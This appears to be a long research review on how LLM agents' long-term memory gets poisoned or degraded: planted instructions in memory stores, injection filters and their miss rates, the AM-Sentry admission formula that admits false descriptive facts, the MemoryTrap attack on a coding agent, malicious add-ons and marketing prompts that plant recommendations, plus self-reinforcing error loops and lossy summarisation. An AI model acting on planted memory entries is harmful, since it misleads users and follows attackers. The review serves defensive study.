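Four of the five systems stored almost everything, including fragments and paraphrases, so the differences between them arise after storage. Graphiti keeps the full text of an episode, but its search returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, those facts left out the attacker's instruction. Mem0 lost some of the attack text earlier, when a model extracted facts from the session to write to memory.

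The agent acted on a planted instruction in plain text in about a quarter of the tasks where it retrieved one, but in 14% with Mem0. Refining the text mainly raised this rate, for example from 24% to 64% in Letta. The ten-session calculation assumes independence, which does not hold here. In Letta, plain text affected 17% of runs and 15% of all later tasks, so in the runs it affected, it probably affected most later tasks.

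The agent can also copy the false entry itself, because when it acts on a planted instruction, the record of that session also goes into memory. In A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved refined attack text drew at least partly on copies written after the original entry. Deleting only the original would have left those copies in memory.

The effect is much weaker when the memory store already holds many entries. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with tasks from all four fields and about 50 earlier conversations in memory. The share of later tasks affected dropped to 5.3% for Memora, 4.7% for A-MEM and zero for Letta, because with more entries to choose from, the systems included the planted text in the prompt less often. Results from nearly empty stores therefore overstate the risk per task for an agent that has worked for months. But the planted text still affected at least one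 later task in 45% of Memora's runs.

### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to scan documents before the agent reads them. Dash and colleagues tried four filters built to detect prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, caught 68% of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. CommandSans caught 52% but flagged 45% of harmless inputs. Retraining did not solve the problem. For instance, it raised the detection rate of the filter PIGuard from 38% to 48%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

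When attacks are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can mean that most blocked pages are sound. If one page in a thousand is poisoned, PromptArmor at these rates would block about fifteen sound pages for every poisoned one it stopped.

Filters also do worst against text that looks like ordinary content, which is the kind that matters most for factual memory. PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks that contained an instruction or another visible pattern, but 43% of those that looked ordinary. Using smaller models and their own attack emails, Torres and colleagues found a wider gap, with detection rates of 85% for messages in a commanding tone and 6% for polite, descriptive ones. A sentence falsely saying that a laboratory checked D contains nothing for such a filter to detect.

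Another approach labels outside text as untrusted and tells the model not to form memories from it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with attackers who knew about the defence and could adapt to it. A plain instruction alone did little for most models, and GPT-5.5 still stored 95% of the false preferences. An automatically optimised instruction cut Kimi K2.6's rate to 6%, but adapted attacks raised it to 65%. Labels combined with a plain instruction kept the rate below 4% for four of the six models, even against adapted attacks, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 56% to 68%.

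With the instructions in place, the models still saved what a user directly asked them to save. That is a fair test for a personal assistant, whose memories should come from its user. But a research agent learns mostly from papers, datasets and web pages, so a ban on forming memories from outside text would stop much of its work.

Pulipaka and colleagues had better results with detection. A model that scanned documents for planted passages scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating them. Simple classifiers trained on the assistant's internal activity also separated poisoned from clean documents well with as few as 125 training examples. These classifiers need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have.

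Limits on writing come into play after the agent has read the text. AM-Sentry, a defence by Torres and colleagues, judges each candidate entry before it enters the store. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, a language model gives the entry four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness u, reliability r, type t and origin o. Ordinary code then computes

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

and admits the entry if U > 0.4 and V < 0.6. An instruction has type 1 and a plain fact has type 0. The user has origin 1, while an untrusted sender has 0.2. An instruction from a stranger therefore gets V = 0.8, and AM-Sentry rejects it.

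The company's claim about D is admitted. Because it is a fact, t = 0, so V = 0 whatever its origin. If the model rates it as useless for reliability (r = 0) but essential for the work (u = 1), then U = 0.6, which is enough to admit it. Contact details have t = 0.1, so a false email address is admitted nearly as easily. This probably helps to explain why the middle level still admitted at least 70% of the descriptive attack messages with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 71% with GPT-5.4-mini.

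The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist to reject anything likely to change the agent's behaviour. A second model then checks whether the attack has manipulated the first. With three of the four language models, this level admitted 15% of the attack messages on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, could not apply the checklist properly and admitted 77%. Torres and colleagues then added a screen that re-examines entries at retrieval and discards those such as instructions from untrusted sources. Together, the two measures reduced successful attacks to below 12% on average, or 20% with Llama.

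In their tests, the defence reduced usefulness only slightly. For A-MEM, the overlap between the agent's answers and the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test covered only one simulated week of office email and meetings, and the attackers did not know about the defence. A research agent would probably lose more usefulness, because nearly all its sources are external and any finding worth storing could change what it does next. In EAL-Bench, filtering permissions by source blocked far more legitimate work.

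Storing the source with each entry has fewer drawbacks than rejecting the entry. Dash and colleagues also recommend storing it, so that the system can rank doubtful entries lower or quarantine them. In the battery case, the agent would store "the seller's web page states that a laboratory checked D", which is true and gives the agent a reason to check the claim. Developers can also build on existing software. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source layer that screens every read and write according to rules the developer sets.

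### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

Agent Memory Guard comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced a list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, with "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06. They insist that the risks on the list are not theoretical, but their example for this entry, an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, was a security researcher's demonstration.

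OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry, describes another demonstration, which researchers at Cisco called MemoryTrap. A developer copies a software project and asks Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for help. The agent finds that packages are missing and offers to install them. If the developer agrees, a malicious package changes the agent's memory and global settings, which affect later sessions in other projects, even after a restart. Claude Code placed user memories in its system prompt, the part of the input to which the model gives the highest priority. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

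Criminals have begun to use related methods. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 publicly available add-ons for OpenClaw, identified 49 as probably malicious, including one that writes attacker-controlled content to the agent's memory. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, also lists memory implants among the techniques in malicious OpenClaw add-ons. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (May 2026) described more than 34 malicious software packages that steal passwords and cryptocurrency and plant altered instruction files for coding assistants. These files persist like memory, but the attacker's package writes them, not the agent.

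The best-documented attempts to plant false entries come from marketing departments. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were attached to buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Any website owner can get free software for making these buttons.

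Microsoft counted attempts, and it is unknown how many assistants stored the recommendation or later repeated it. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot, its own assistant. All the companies behind the attempts were legitimate businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products.

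## How retrieval reinforces an error

A false entry can multiply without an attacker or any new mistake in reading the evidence. Suppose the store holds the false verdict Q, which the agent wrote after its script checked only one of six files. In session 15, the agent looks up whether D is fit to use, finds Q, computes R, and notes "R computed from D, which passed quality control". In session 16, a search about D may return both entries. The second only repeats the first, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the original check of 40 cells. If the agent takes the agreement as support and writes a third entry, the claim becomes easier to find and looks better established. Copies of attack text built up in A-MEM in much the same way.

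### Agents repeat their past runs

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent's later work depends on which records of past tasks it adds to its memory and which it deletes. When a new task closely resembled the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output often closely resembled the recorded output. The paper calls this experience-following.

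Experience-following is useful when the recorded solution was right, but the agent also tends to repeat solutions that were wrong. If it stores the repeated error too, it has two bad examples to retrieve for the next similar task. Xiong and colleagues found that such errors compound and degrade later performance, an effect they call error propagation. According to tianpan.co's *The Forgetting Problem* (2026), a blog post about this line of research, agents that stored every run ended up with more than 2,400 records and got 13% of medical reasoning tasks right. That figure doesn't separate the effect of wrong records from that of clutter.

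In the 2025 version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, which covers three agents with different tasks, adding records selectively and later deleting some raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points over the baseline policies. The combination also helped when the mix of tasks changed and when memory was limited.

Selecting records by whether the run succeeded is not enough, because some runs that look correct make poor examples. Xiong and colleagues call this problem misaligned experience replay. For instance, an agent might skip the temperature check on a small dataset that happens to be sound, get the right answer, and store the run as a success. Retrieving that record before working on D would encourage the agent to skip the check again.

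Xiong and colleagues propose using later tasks to judge stored records. If the tasks that retrieve a record repeatedly go badly, the agent has a reason to delete it. This takes no extra work when those tasks are already evaluated, as when the agent's answer to a medical question is checked against a known answer. Our research agent has no answer key for R, so a record that misleads it may never be rated poorly.

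### The false share after each write

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop of repeated copying to its simplest form. An agent answers the same question repeatedly from an append-only store. At each step it retrieves k entries, answers from them, and adds its answer to the store as a new entry. Similar loops can run through rules that an agent rewrites from its own results, or through web pages that models write and later retrieve, but here the agent only reads entries and adds new ones.

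Let the store contain n entries, of which F are false, so that the false share is f = F/n. Let g_eff(f) be the probability that the agent's next answer is false. The store then has n + 1 entries, and the expected number of false ones is F + g_eff(f). The expected change in the false share is

(F + g_eff(f)) / (n + 1) − F/n = (g_eff(f) − f) / (n + 1)

Chen and colleagues write this as approximately (g_eff(f) − f)/n, since n and n + 1 are nearly equal in a large store. For example, if 3 of 10 entries are false and the next answer has a 50% chance of being false, the expected share after one write is (3 + 0.5)/11 = 0.318, up from 0.3. The expected share rises when the chance of writing a false entry is higher than the current false share, and falls when it is lower. Each write changes the share less as the store grows. With 300 false entries among 1,000, an answer with the same 50% chance would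 raise the expected share only from 0.3 to 0.3002.

The value of g_eff depends on what the agent retrieves and on how it reacts. The reaction is the copy function g, the probability that the agent asserts a falsehood given the fraction of retrieved entries that assert one. If P(j) is the probability that j of the k retrieved entries are false, then

g_eff(f) = P(0) g(0) + P(1) g(1/k) + … + P(k) g(1)

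If an agent repeated one of its retrieved entries at random, g(φ) would equal φ, and the false share would not drift on average. Language models instead favor one answer more strongly than its share of the retrieved entries. Chen and colleagues gave their models eight entries at a time. Google's Gemma 3 27B repeated the falsehood 4% of the time when five entries were false, 10% when six were, and 93% when seven were. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-8B was easier to mislead, with rates of 68%, 88% and 90%.

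A majority of true entries therefore tends to produce more true entries, and a large majority of false ones tends to produce more false ones. But the false share can never reach 1 if the store began with any true entry, because an append-only store removes nothing. Starting with 9 false entries of 10 and adding 150 false answers gives

(9 + 150) / (10 + 150) = 159/160 ≈ 0.994

The one true entry is still in memory, but a random draw of eight entries from 160 includes it only 5% of the time. Even when given one true entry and seven false ones, Gemma usually repeated the falsehood.

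When more true entries remain in memory, asking a question repeatedly can still produce the correct answer. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and drew from each one eight times. Four models answered correctly in 13% to 23% of single attempts, but gave the correct answer at least once in eight attempts for 63% to 75% of the questions. An agent that checks its memory only once could miss that its answers are inconsistent.

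### Mostly clean or mostly false

In the main experiment, the agent tracked one invented figure, such as the revenue of a fictional company. The false version differed from the true one in one digit. The store began with nine false entries and one true entry. The agent answered 150 times, each time from eight entries drawn at random. The prompt did not warn that entries might be wrong.

Five open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters made 220 runs on 44 topics. By the end, about half or more of the memory store was false in 173 runs, and about 31% or less was false in 39. Only 8 runs (3.6%) ended in between, compared with the 20.6% expected if results had been evenly spread. A developer could infer very little about any particular agent from the average final false share of 79%, because only 18 of the 220 runs ended within 10 percentage points of it.

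Two of Gemma's runs show how a small difference can decide the result. In both, the first draw contained seven false entries and one true entry. In one run, Gemma answered correctly at the first step, went on to write the truth 148 times out of 150, and ended with a store that was 7% false. In the other, it first repeated the falsehood, wrote it 146 times in all, and ended with a store that was 99% false. Across the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen by the second step predicted the outcome in 12.

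The copy function accounts for much of the tendency of stores to end mostly false. Chen and colleagues replaced each model with a simulated agent that copied falsehoods at the model's measured rates. In the simulation, 61% of Gemma's stores ended mostly false, compared with 68% in the real runs. But the rates have to be measured on enough topics. When they came from only three, the simulation predicted 9% for Gemma.

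Results from other starting points fit less well. Gemma also made 20 runs from stores in which five of the ten entries were false. Eight entries drawn from such a store include three, four or five false ones, and in the main experiment Gemma copied a falsehood from such a mixture only 3% to 4% of the time. At that rate the stores should have become cleaner, yet 15 of the 20 ended mostly false. A likely explanation is that such mixtures came up in the main experiment mostly when the store was already recovering, and so on topics where Gemma seldom copied falsehoods. Topic and the particular false value together explained 58% of the variation in the final false share, while the choice of model explained 6%.

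When Gemma's store started with one false entry in ten, it ended mostly false in half of the runs. This is the more worrying case for the false Q, because an agent's store usually begins with few errors on a topic.

The loop also occurred in larger models. Their memory store became mostly false in 34 of 40 runs (85%), though Chen and colleagues had expected this in fewer than half. It happened in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o, both since superseded. A summary in the paper gives 78.6% for frontier models, but this seems to be a labelling error, because it matches the rate for the five open-weight models (173 of 220).

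### When the model already knows the answer

A model has no knowledge of an invented company, so it can get the answer only from the store. To test the effect of prior knowledge, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 36 real places and their capitals, using another real capital as the false answer. When every retrieved entry was false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. With invented facts, they repeated it every time under the same condition.

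The difference in outcomes was even larger. Two of the models, Granite 4.1 8B and Ministral 8B, ran the full loop on the real facts. When nine of ten entries were false at the start, their stores ended mostly false in about 17% of 360 runs, compared with 76% for invented facts. The result of a new battery experiment is more like an invented fact, because nothing in the model's training contradicts a wrong value for R. A research agent may therefore be most vulnerable to errors about new findings, which are what make its work worthwhile.

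Chen and colleagues also derived a threshold for whether a few false entries will grow into many. When f is small, the chance that a draw of k entries contains one false entry is about kf, and draws with more than one are rare. The agent copies that one entry with probability g(1/k), so

g_eff(f) ≈ k f g(1/k)

This is larger than f when g(1/k) is larger than 1/k. With eight retrieved entries, the false share should grow if the agent copies a lone falsehood more than 12.5% of the time, and shrink otherwise.

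The rule predicted the right direction in 353 of 360 runs on real facts that began with one false entry in ten, and in 39 of 40 runs on invented facts. But about 19 of the 360 runs ended mostly false, so a rule that always predicted improvement could have been right up to 341 times. The copying rates also came from the same runs they were supposed to predict, so a developer could not have used them to forecast the outcome. The threshold is still a useful guide to what to measure, namely how an agent treats one false entry among several true ones.

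### Gates, source marks and early checks

One safeguard is to store an answer only if it agrees with most of the retrieved entries. This rule helped or made no difference in all five models when the store began mostly true. When nine of ten entries were false, it raised the false share of the store above 99% with every model. A model that noticed the one true entry and answered correctly could no longer save that answer, because it disagreed with the majority.

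The gate counts earlier entries as independent evidence, even though many are the agent's own copies. In the battery case, ten entries saying that D passed would outweigh one saying that the script stopped at file 2, although all ten come from the same incomplete check. Chen and colleagues tested only this simple gate, and most gates in real systems also use other signals, such as how useful or recent an entry is. The result is a reason not to count agreement among entries as evidence before establishing that they have separate origins.

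Marking the source of each entry also gave mixed results. With nine of ten entries false at the start, marks lowered the chance that the store ended mostly false in only two of the five models. In one model they cut the rate of copying from 80% to 22%, and in another they raised it from 31% to 58%. Marks helped when entries with better marks were more likely to be right. In all five models, scrambled marks gave results closer to those of misleading marks than to the midpoint between misleading and accurate ones.

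When Chen and colleagues tried marks with intermediate accuracy, however, no model improved steadily as the marks became more accurate. Marking an entry as "written by the agent" is also of limited use for choosing an answer, because the accuracy of the agent's own entries depends on what it had read. The mark may still help an investigator find the original check.

Adding verified true entries did help, particularly at the start. Suppose that ten of the next 150 writes are true by design and the store begins with ten entries. A true entry leaves the number of false entries unchanged while n grows to n + 1, so it multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1). Over ten such entries, the factors multiply to the following:

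- If they come first, the store grows from 10 to 20 entries, and the false share falls to 10/20 = 0.50 of its previous value.
- If they are spread evenly, the combined factor is about (10/160)^(10/150) ≈ 0.83.
- If they come last, the store grows from 150 to 160 entries, and the factor is 150/160 ≈ 0.94.

These factors can mislead, because the order of the writes does not affect the final count. If the other 140 answers were the same in each case, all three stores would end with the same false share. Early true entries have a lasting effect only because they change what the agent retrieves next, which changes what it writes in those 140 answers.

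The experiments supported this. Chen and colleagues inserted 5, 15 or 45 true entries among the 150 writes, again starting with nine false entries out of ten. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with mostly false entries. Without any inserted entries, 47% did.

| True entries inserted | At the start | Spread evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| 15 | 20 | 33 | 40 |
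| 45 | 7 | 20 | 47 |

Five early entries did better than 45 late ones. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so one run shifts it by about 7 percentage points, and these topics were easier than most, since 79% of the 220 runs in the main experiment ended mostly false. But the order held in a larger test with 220 runs for each combination, using 45, 75 and 120 inserted entries. It therefore makes sense for a research agent to use its limited checks on a new dataset before it computes anything from it. Rerunning the check on D would take the same amount of work in session 2 as in session 20, but by session 20 the agent may have written "D passed" a dozen times.

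### What similarity search changes

All these results assume that the agent draws entries on a topic at random, but most agents rank entries by similarity. When Chen and colleagues switched to a similarity search, the share of runs that ended mostly false dropped from 53% to 3% if one entry in ten was false at the start, and rose from 93% to 100% if nine in ten were.

In a preliminary test, the search returned the same eight entries at all 59 consecutive steps examined, while random draws never repeated the same set. With random retrieval, entries that are a minority in the store can occasionally make up most of a draw, which can improve a bad store or degrade a good one. A fixed ranking removes that chance, so the store tends to move further in the direction it started.

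The ranking could not favour the true entry either, because the two versions differ only in one digit of the answer, and the question doesn't contain that digit. Chen and colleagues compared three ranking methods, and none usefully separated the true entry from the false one. The two that compare words or characters gave every entry on the topic the same score and returned the oldest ones. An agent that searches this way might never retrieve later corrections.

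The percentages in the random-draw experiments are a poor guide to what would happen in a deployed agent. Real agents ask different questions, consult outside sources, and may write several entries per session or none, and the model leaves all of this out. It is safer to generalize the finding that the first few entries on a topic can have a large influence on all later ones.

### Stores that overwrite

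An overwriting store follows different arithmetic, because a new version of an entry can remove an error instead of only diluting it. Suppose that at each update a clean entry goes bad with probability a, and that the update fixes a bad entry with probability b. If f is the current share of bad entries, the expected share after the update is

f′ = (1 − b) f + a (1 − f)

The share stops changing when as many entries go bad as the updates repair, so that b f = a (1 − f). Solving for f gives

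f = a / (a + b)

For instance, if a = 0.02 and b = 0.08, the long-run share is 0.02/0.10 = 20%. The starting share affects only how long the store takes to approach that level. A store that is 90% bad would be about 44% bad after ten updates and would keep falling toward 20%. An error would last 1/b = 12.5 updates on average.

In *RoMeRL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the long-run formula is an upper bound when a is the highest rate at which entries go bad and b is the lowest rate at which the system fixes them. Their system keeps at most four records of past runs for each task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the latest failure, and the failure that has proved most useful. New runs replace these records instead of adding to them.

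In the proof by Yang and colleagues, a bad entry is a record, which may be true, that looks useful but contributes nothing or does harm. An agent usually retrieves several records at once and gives all of them credit when the task succeeds. A worthless record that is often retrieved alongside good ones can therefore also get credit, which makes the agent more likely to retrieve it again. Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap. By retrieving the record more often, the agent can estimate more precisely how well tasks go when it is present, but still can't tell whether the record caused the success.

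To test RoMeRL, its developers emptied the key content of 10% of the entries after the first round of a set of operating-system tasks, leaving the titles intact so that searches would still find the entries. Nine rounds later, 0.15% of RoMeRL's entries were still empty or were copies of the damage, compared with 1.02% for MemRL, which stores each run separately. When an agent using MemRL retrieved an empty entry, it wrote one more entry with the same empty action, a small case of experience-following. RoMeRL replaced most of the damaged entries within three rounds. In the final round, its success rate was 82.0%, while MemRL's was 79.2%.

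Yang and colleagues did not measure a or b. Measuring them would require running the same task with and without each record. An empty entry is much easier to replace than a plausible false one, because a run gains nothing from relying on an empty entry. For Q, b could be close to zero if no later session repeats the check.

The formula also treats a as constant. If agents copy errors from what they retrieve, clean entries will go bad faster as the share of bad entries grows, and even a store that overwrites could get stuck with a high share of bad entries. Unlike an append-only store, it could also lose its last true entry. The advantage of overwriting therefore depends on whether the updates bring in evidence from outside the store.

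### Errors that fade

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a single false statement into a conversation and found that its influence usually faded. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each, about topics such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. At turn 3, the assistant gave either a correct answer or one that differed only in the target fact, and the researchers tracked the effects over the next 12 turns.

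The false answer can affect later turns if the assistant saves it to memory, or if the user believes it and asks a follow-up question that assumes it is true. To separate these two routes, Xiao and colleagues continued every conversation in four versions, with another model playing the user.

| Memory updated with | User's next question based on | Effect it shows |
|---|---|---|
| the correct answer | the correct answer | none (baseline) |
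| the false answer | the correct answer | memory alone |
| the correct answer | the false answer | the user's question alone |
| the false answer | the false answer | both together |

After this split, each version continued independently. The difference between a version and the baseline measures the error's remaining effect. With both routes open, the false statement raised the share of erroneous replies in the next turn by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 points for OLMo3-7B. Twelve turns later, the increases were 4 and 7 points.

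Replies alone understate the error's effect, because the conversation may have moved on to another subject. So Xiao and colleagues also asked about the target fact directly, without letting this question affect the conversation. The false answer raised the rate of wrong answers to the direct question one turn later by 94 points for Qwen and 77 for OLMo. These effects faded more slowly than the effect on ordinary replies. A false statement about D could similarly disappear from an agent's reports while the agent works on something else, then return when the agent next plans an experiment with D.

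Errors that entered through memory generally lasted longer than those that entered through the user's question. Using both routes had an effect about equal to the sum of their separate effects, or smaller, probably because one route is often enough to produce the error. False preferences lasted longest with Qwen, and false plans lasted longest with OLMo. Error rates were lower overall when a second model judged the replies, but the effects were in the same direction and memory was still the stronger route.

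These results are compatible with the runaway stores in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Their agent answered one question 150 times and stored every answer, so it had many opportunities to repeat a false answer and store it again. In Xiao and colleagues' conversations, the false statement entered once, and later turns were often about something else. Their main memory system also rewrote its contents after every turn and could drop the error each time. When they switched to a system that stores each turn as a separate entry, the false entry stayed in memory and its effect on the stored record remained high. An error about D is therefore more likely to grow if the agent keeps returning to D and saves its conclusion each time.

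Xiao and colleagues tested two small models and kept only the conversations in which the false answer reached memory (125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo). The results therefore show how errors develop once stored, but not how often agents store them.

Xiao and colleagues also tested which correction works best. In conversations with Qwen, they intervened once, three turns after the error, by restoring the memory, the dialogue history, or both. They then measured how much more often the assistant gave the false answer to direct questions than in the clean version.

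| Correction | Remaining effect (percentage points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Dialogue only | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

Correcting the memory removed most of the effect, but the false statement in the dialogue could still influence later answers. The researchers knew which statement was false and had a clean version of the same conversation, while a working agent has neither. Even so, the results suggest that if the agent deletes the false Q halfway through session 16, it should also remove "D passed quality control" from its current context. Otherwise, it may write the claim back into the store when the session ends.

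## How summarising and rewriting memory adds errors

Consolidation can make a true entry false, whereas repeated copying can only multiply an entry that is already false. Suppose the research agent had recorded its crashed check correctly: "checked file 1 of 6 (40 of 240 cells), found no fault, script stopped at file 2". At the end of the week, it condenses dozens of notes into a page, and this one becomes "partial quality check of D, no faults found". A month later, it condenses the weekly pages, and the line becomes "D passed quality control". The store now holds the false verdict Q, as in the earlier example, although this time the first entry was correct.

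Agents summarise their logs despite this risk because raw logs grow without limit, and because a longer input can make a model less accurate even when it still contains the necessary information. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking compaction, cites reported accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% from this effect, and notes that agent systems often compact well before the context window is full. Raw logs are also hard to reuse on new tasks. A log of cleaning one laboratory's data is full of file names and error messages that do not apply to the next dataset, but a good rule drawn from that log might apply.

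When a summary replaces the history, the agent can no longer check the summary against the original. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors in the compacted text cannot be detected from that text alone.

### What summaries leave out

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what coding agents lose when they summarise their own context. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a command-line program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt asked the model to keep constraints. The agent writes each summary from the previous one, so it cannot recover a rule that an earlier summary left out.

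This rise may be partly due to which models ran longest. The GPT models probably wrote most of the late summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary on average, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The losses hardly showed in the task scores, which stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can reread its code from disk, while the rules exist only in its context. They found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary omitted 6% of the users' feature requirements but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. In the battery project, D is on disk too, but the words "40 of 240 cells" may exist only in a note.

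Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeatedly compact 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for real agents, aiming to halve the text each time. After one round 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five 10% did. Shortening can also reverse a rule. LLMLingua-2, a tool that deletes words it rates as uninformative, dropped the negation from a note that began "Patient is allergic to penicillin. Never prescribe".

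The proposed remedy sorts every line by type before compaction, copies rules and procedures word for word, and compresses the rest. It kept 96% of the safety rules over five rounds, but only about half of the factual beliefs survived when the memory was compressed to half its size once. The scope of the check on D would probably count as a belief or a past event, so this remedy would do little to preserve it.

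*Use and Disuse* (2026) proposes a consolidation prompt that also protects facts. Once the agent has accepted something as knowledge, it must keep that item in full in every later rewrite. The item "is not judged again", though a later statement may revise it. This rule would preserve "40 of 240 cells", but it would preserve a false Q equally well.

### Errors that survive a rewrite

Some agents keep one running summary and rewrite it after every action. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, write the update as

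p_t = f(g, p_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Each new summary depends on the current subtask, the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. Because the previous summary is an input, a false claim in it can pass into the new one even if the agent makes no further mistakes. Choi and colleagues call this self-consistency bias.

In one run in a text-based simulation, the model wrote in its summary that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot. It repeated that claim over several more updates, even though each included an observation that the pot was empty, until the claim became vague and then disappeared. Meanwhile, the location became wrong again.

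So an agent that has just fixed one claim may not have checked the others against the same evidence. The pot claim also disappeared without being properly corrected, because the summary never recorded that the pot was empty. The run came from a small model, and Choi and colleagues picked it afterwards to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The main experiments trained the model with extra objectives, such as predicting rewards from its memory. Adding reward prediction raised the average score on unseen science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. It is unknown whether the summaries also contained fewer false claims, because the higher score could have come from the training's effect on how the agent chose its actions.

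### Lessons that become less useful

Many agents also distil lessons from completed tasks and revise them as more tasks come in. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these lessons improve with experience. They compared three ways of presenting the same runs to the model that writes the memory:

- **Static-All:** the model reads all the runs and writes the memory in one pass.
- **Static-Group:** it does this separately for each type of task, and the researchers join the results.
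- **Stream:** the runs arrive in batches, and the model revises its memory after each batch, as a working agent would.

With streaming, the memory usually helped at first and then became less useful. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, scores peaked after about 20 updates, then fell until the test ended at 100, sometimes to below the score without memory. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate was 64% with lessons from 8 examples but 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, streaming scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than consolidating the whole pool of runs at once.

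Poor runs could explain such a decline, so Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, a test in which every example was correct. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a change, and the model has to write a program that makes the change. Six families of rules determine which objects change, such as those inside a hollow frame, and seven operations, such as recolouring, determine how they change.

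The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it distil lessons from them before trying the same puzzles again. When it consolidated everything in one pass, it solved 18, but when it updated its memory after every puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round. According to the paper's abstract, the model failed 54% of the puzzles, but according to the body, it solved 54%. The counts support the body, since 10 of 19 is 53%.

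Across ten repetitions, the gap between the two methods was smaller, with accuracy averaging 55.8% for streaming and 70.0% for one pass. The fall from 100% also exaggerates the damage, because the researchers had selected puzzles that the model had solved, probably sometimes by luck. They therefore ran a wider test on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least five of ten attempts.

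| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Consolidated, round 1 | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Consolidated, round 10 | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The 20-point drop in average accuracy is a better estimate of the damage. Luck can hardly explain the last column. If the model solves a puzzle half of the time, it has only about a 0.1% chance of failing that puzzle ten times in a row, yet this happened with 13 puzzles by round 10.

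### Stronger agents and raw records

Zhang and colleagues also let a general-purpose coding agent inspect, revise and delete its own memory. They ran it with four models at their highest reasoning settings and tested each on 50 puzzles. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
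| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four declined from their best point, but Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it. The declines are somewhat uncertain because the best of many measurements tends to be a lucky one, and GPT-5.5 and Claude fell by only six and five puzzles. The pattern is more convincing because each of seven published memory systems also declined after its peak in at least one setting, though LangMem, for example, showed no decline on WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5.

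Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so long inputs do not explain the decline. An automatic search for a better prompt recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy on the previously solved puzzles from 47.9% to 66.3%. However, the best prompt it found had the model treat its memory as a tentative hint and ignore it in case of conflict.

The agents did much better when they put past solutions directly in the prompt instead of consolidating them into lessons. On new puzzles from the same families, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without memory, 76.6% with the past solutions as code, and 43.2% with the lessons after 400 steps of streamed consolidation. Consolidation had therefore lost most of the benefit of the past solutions.

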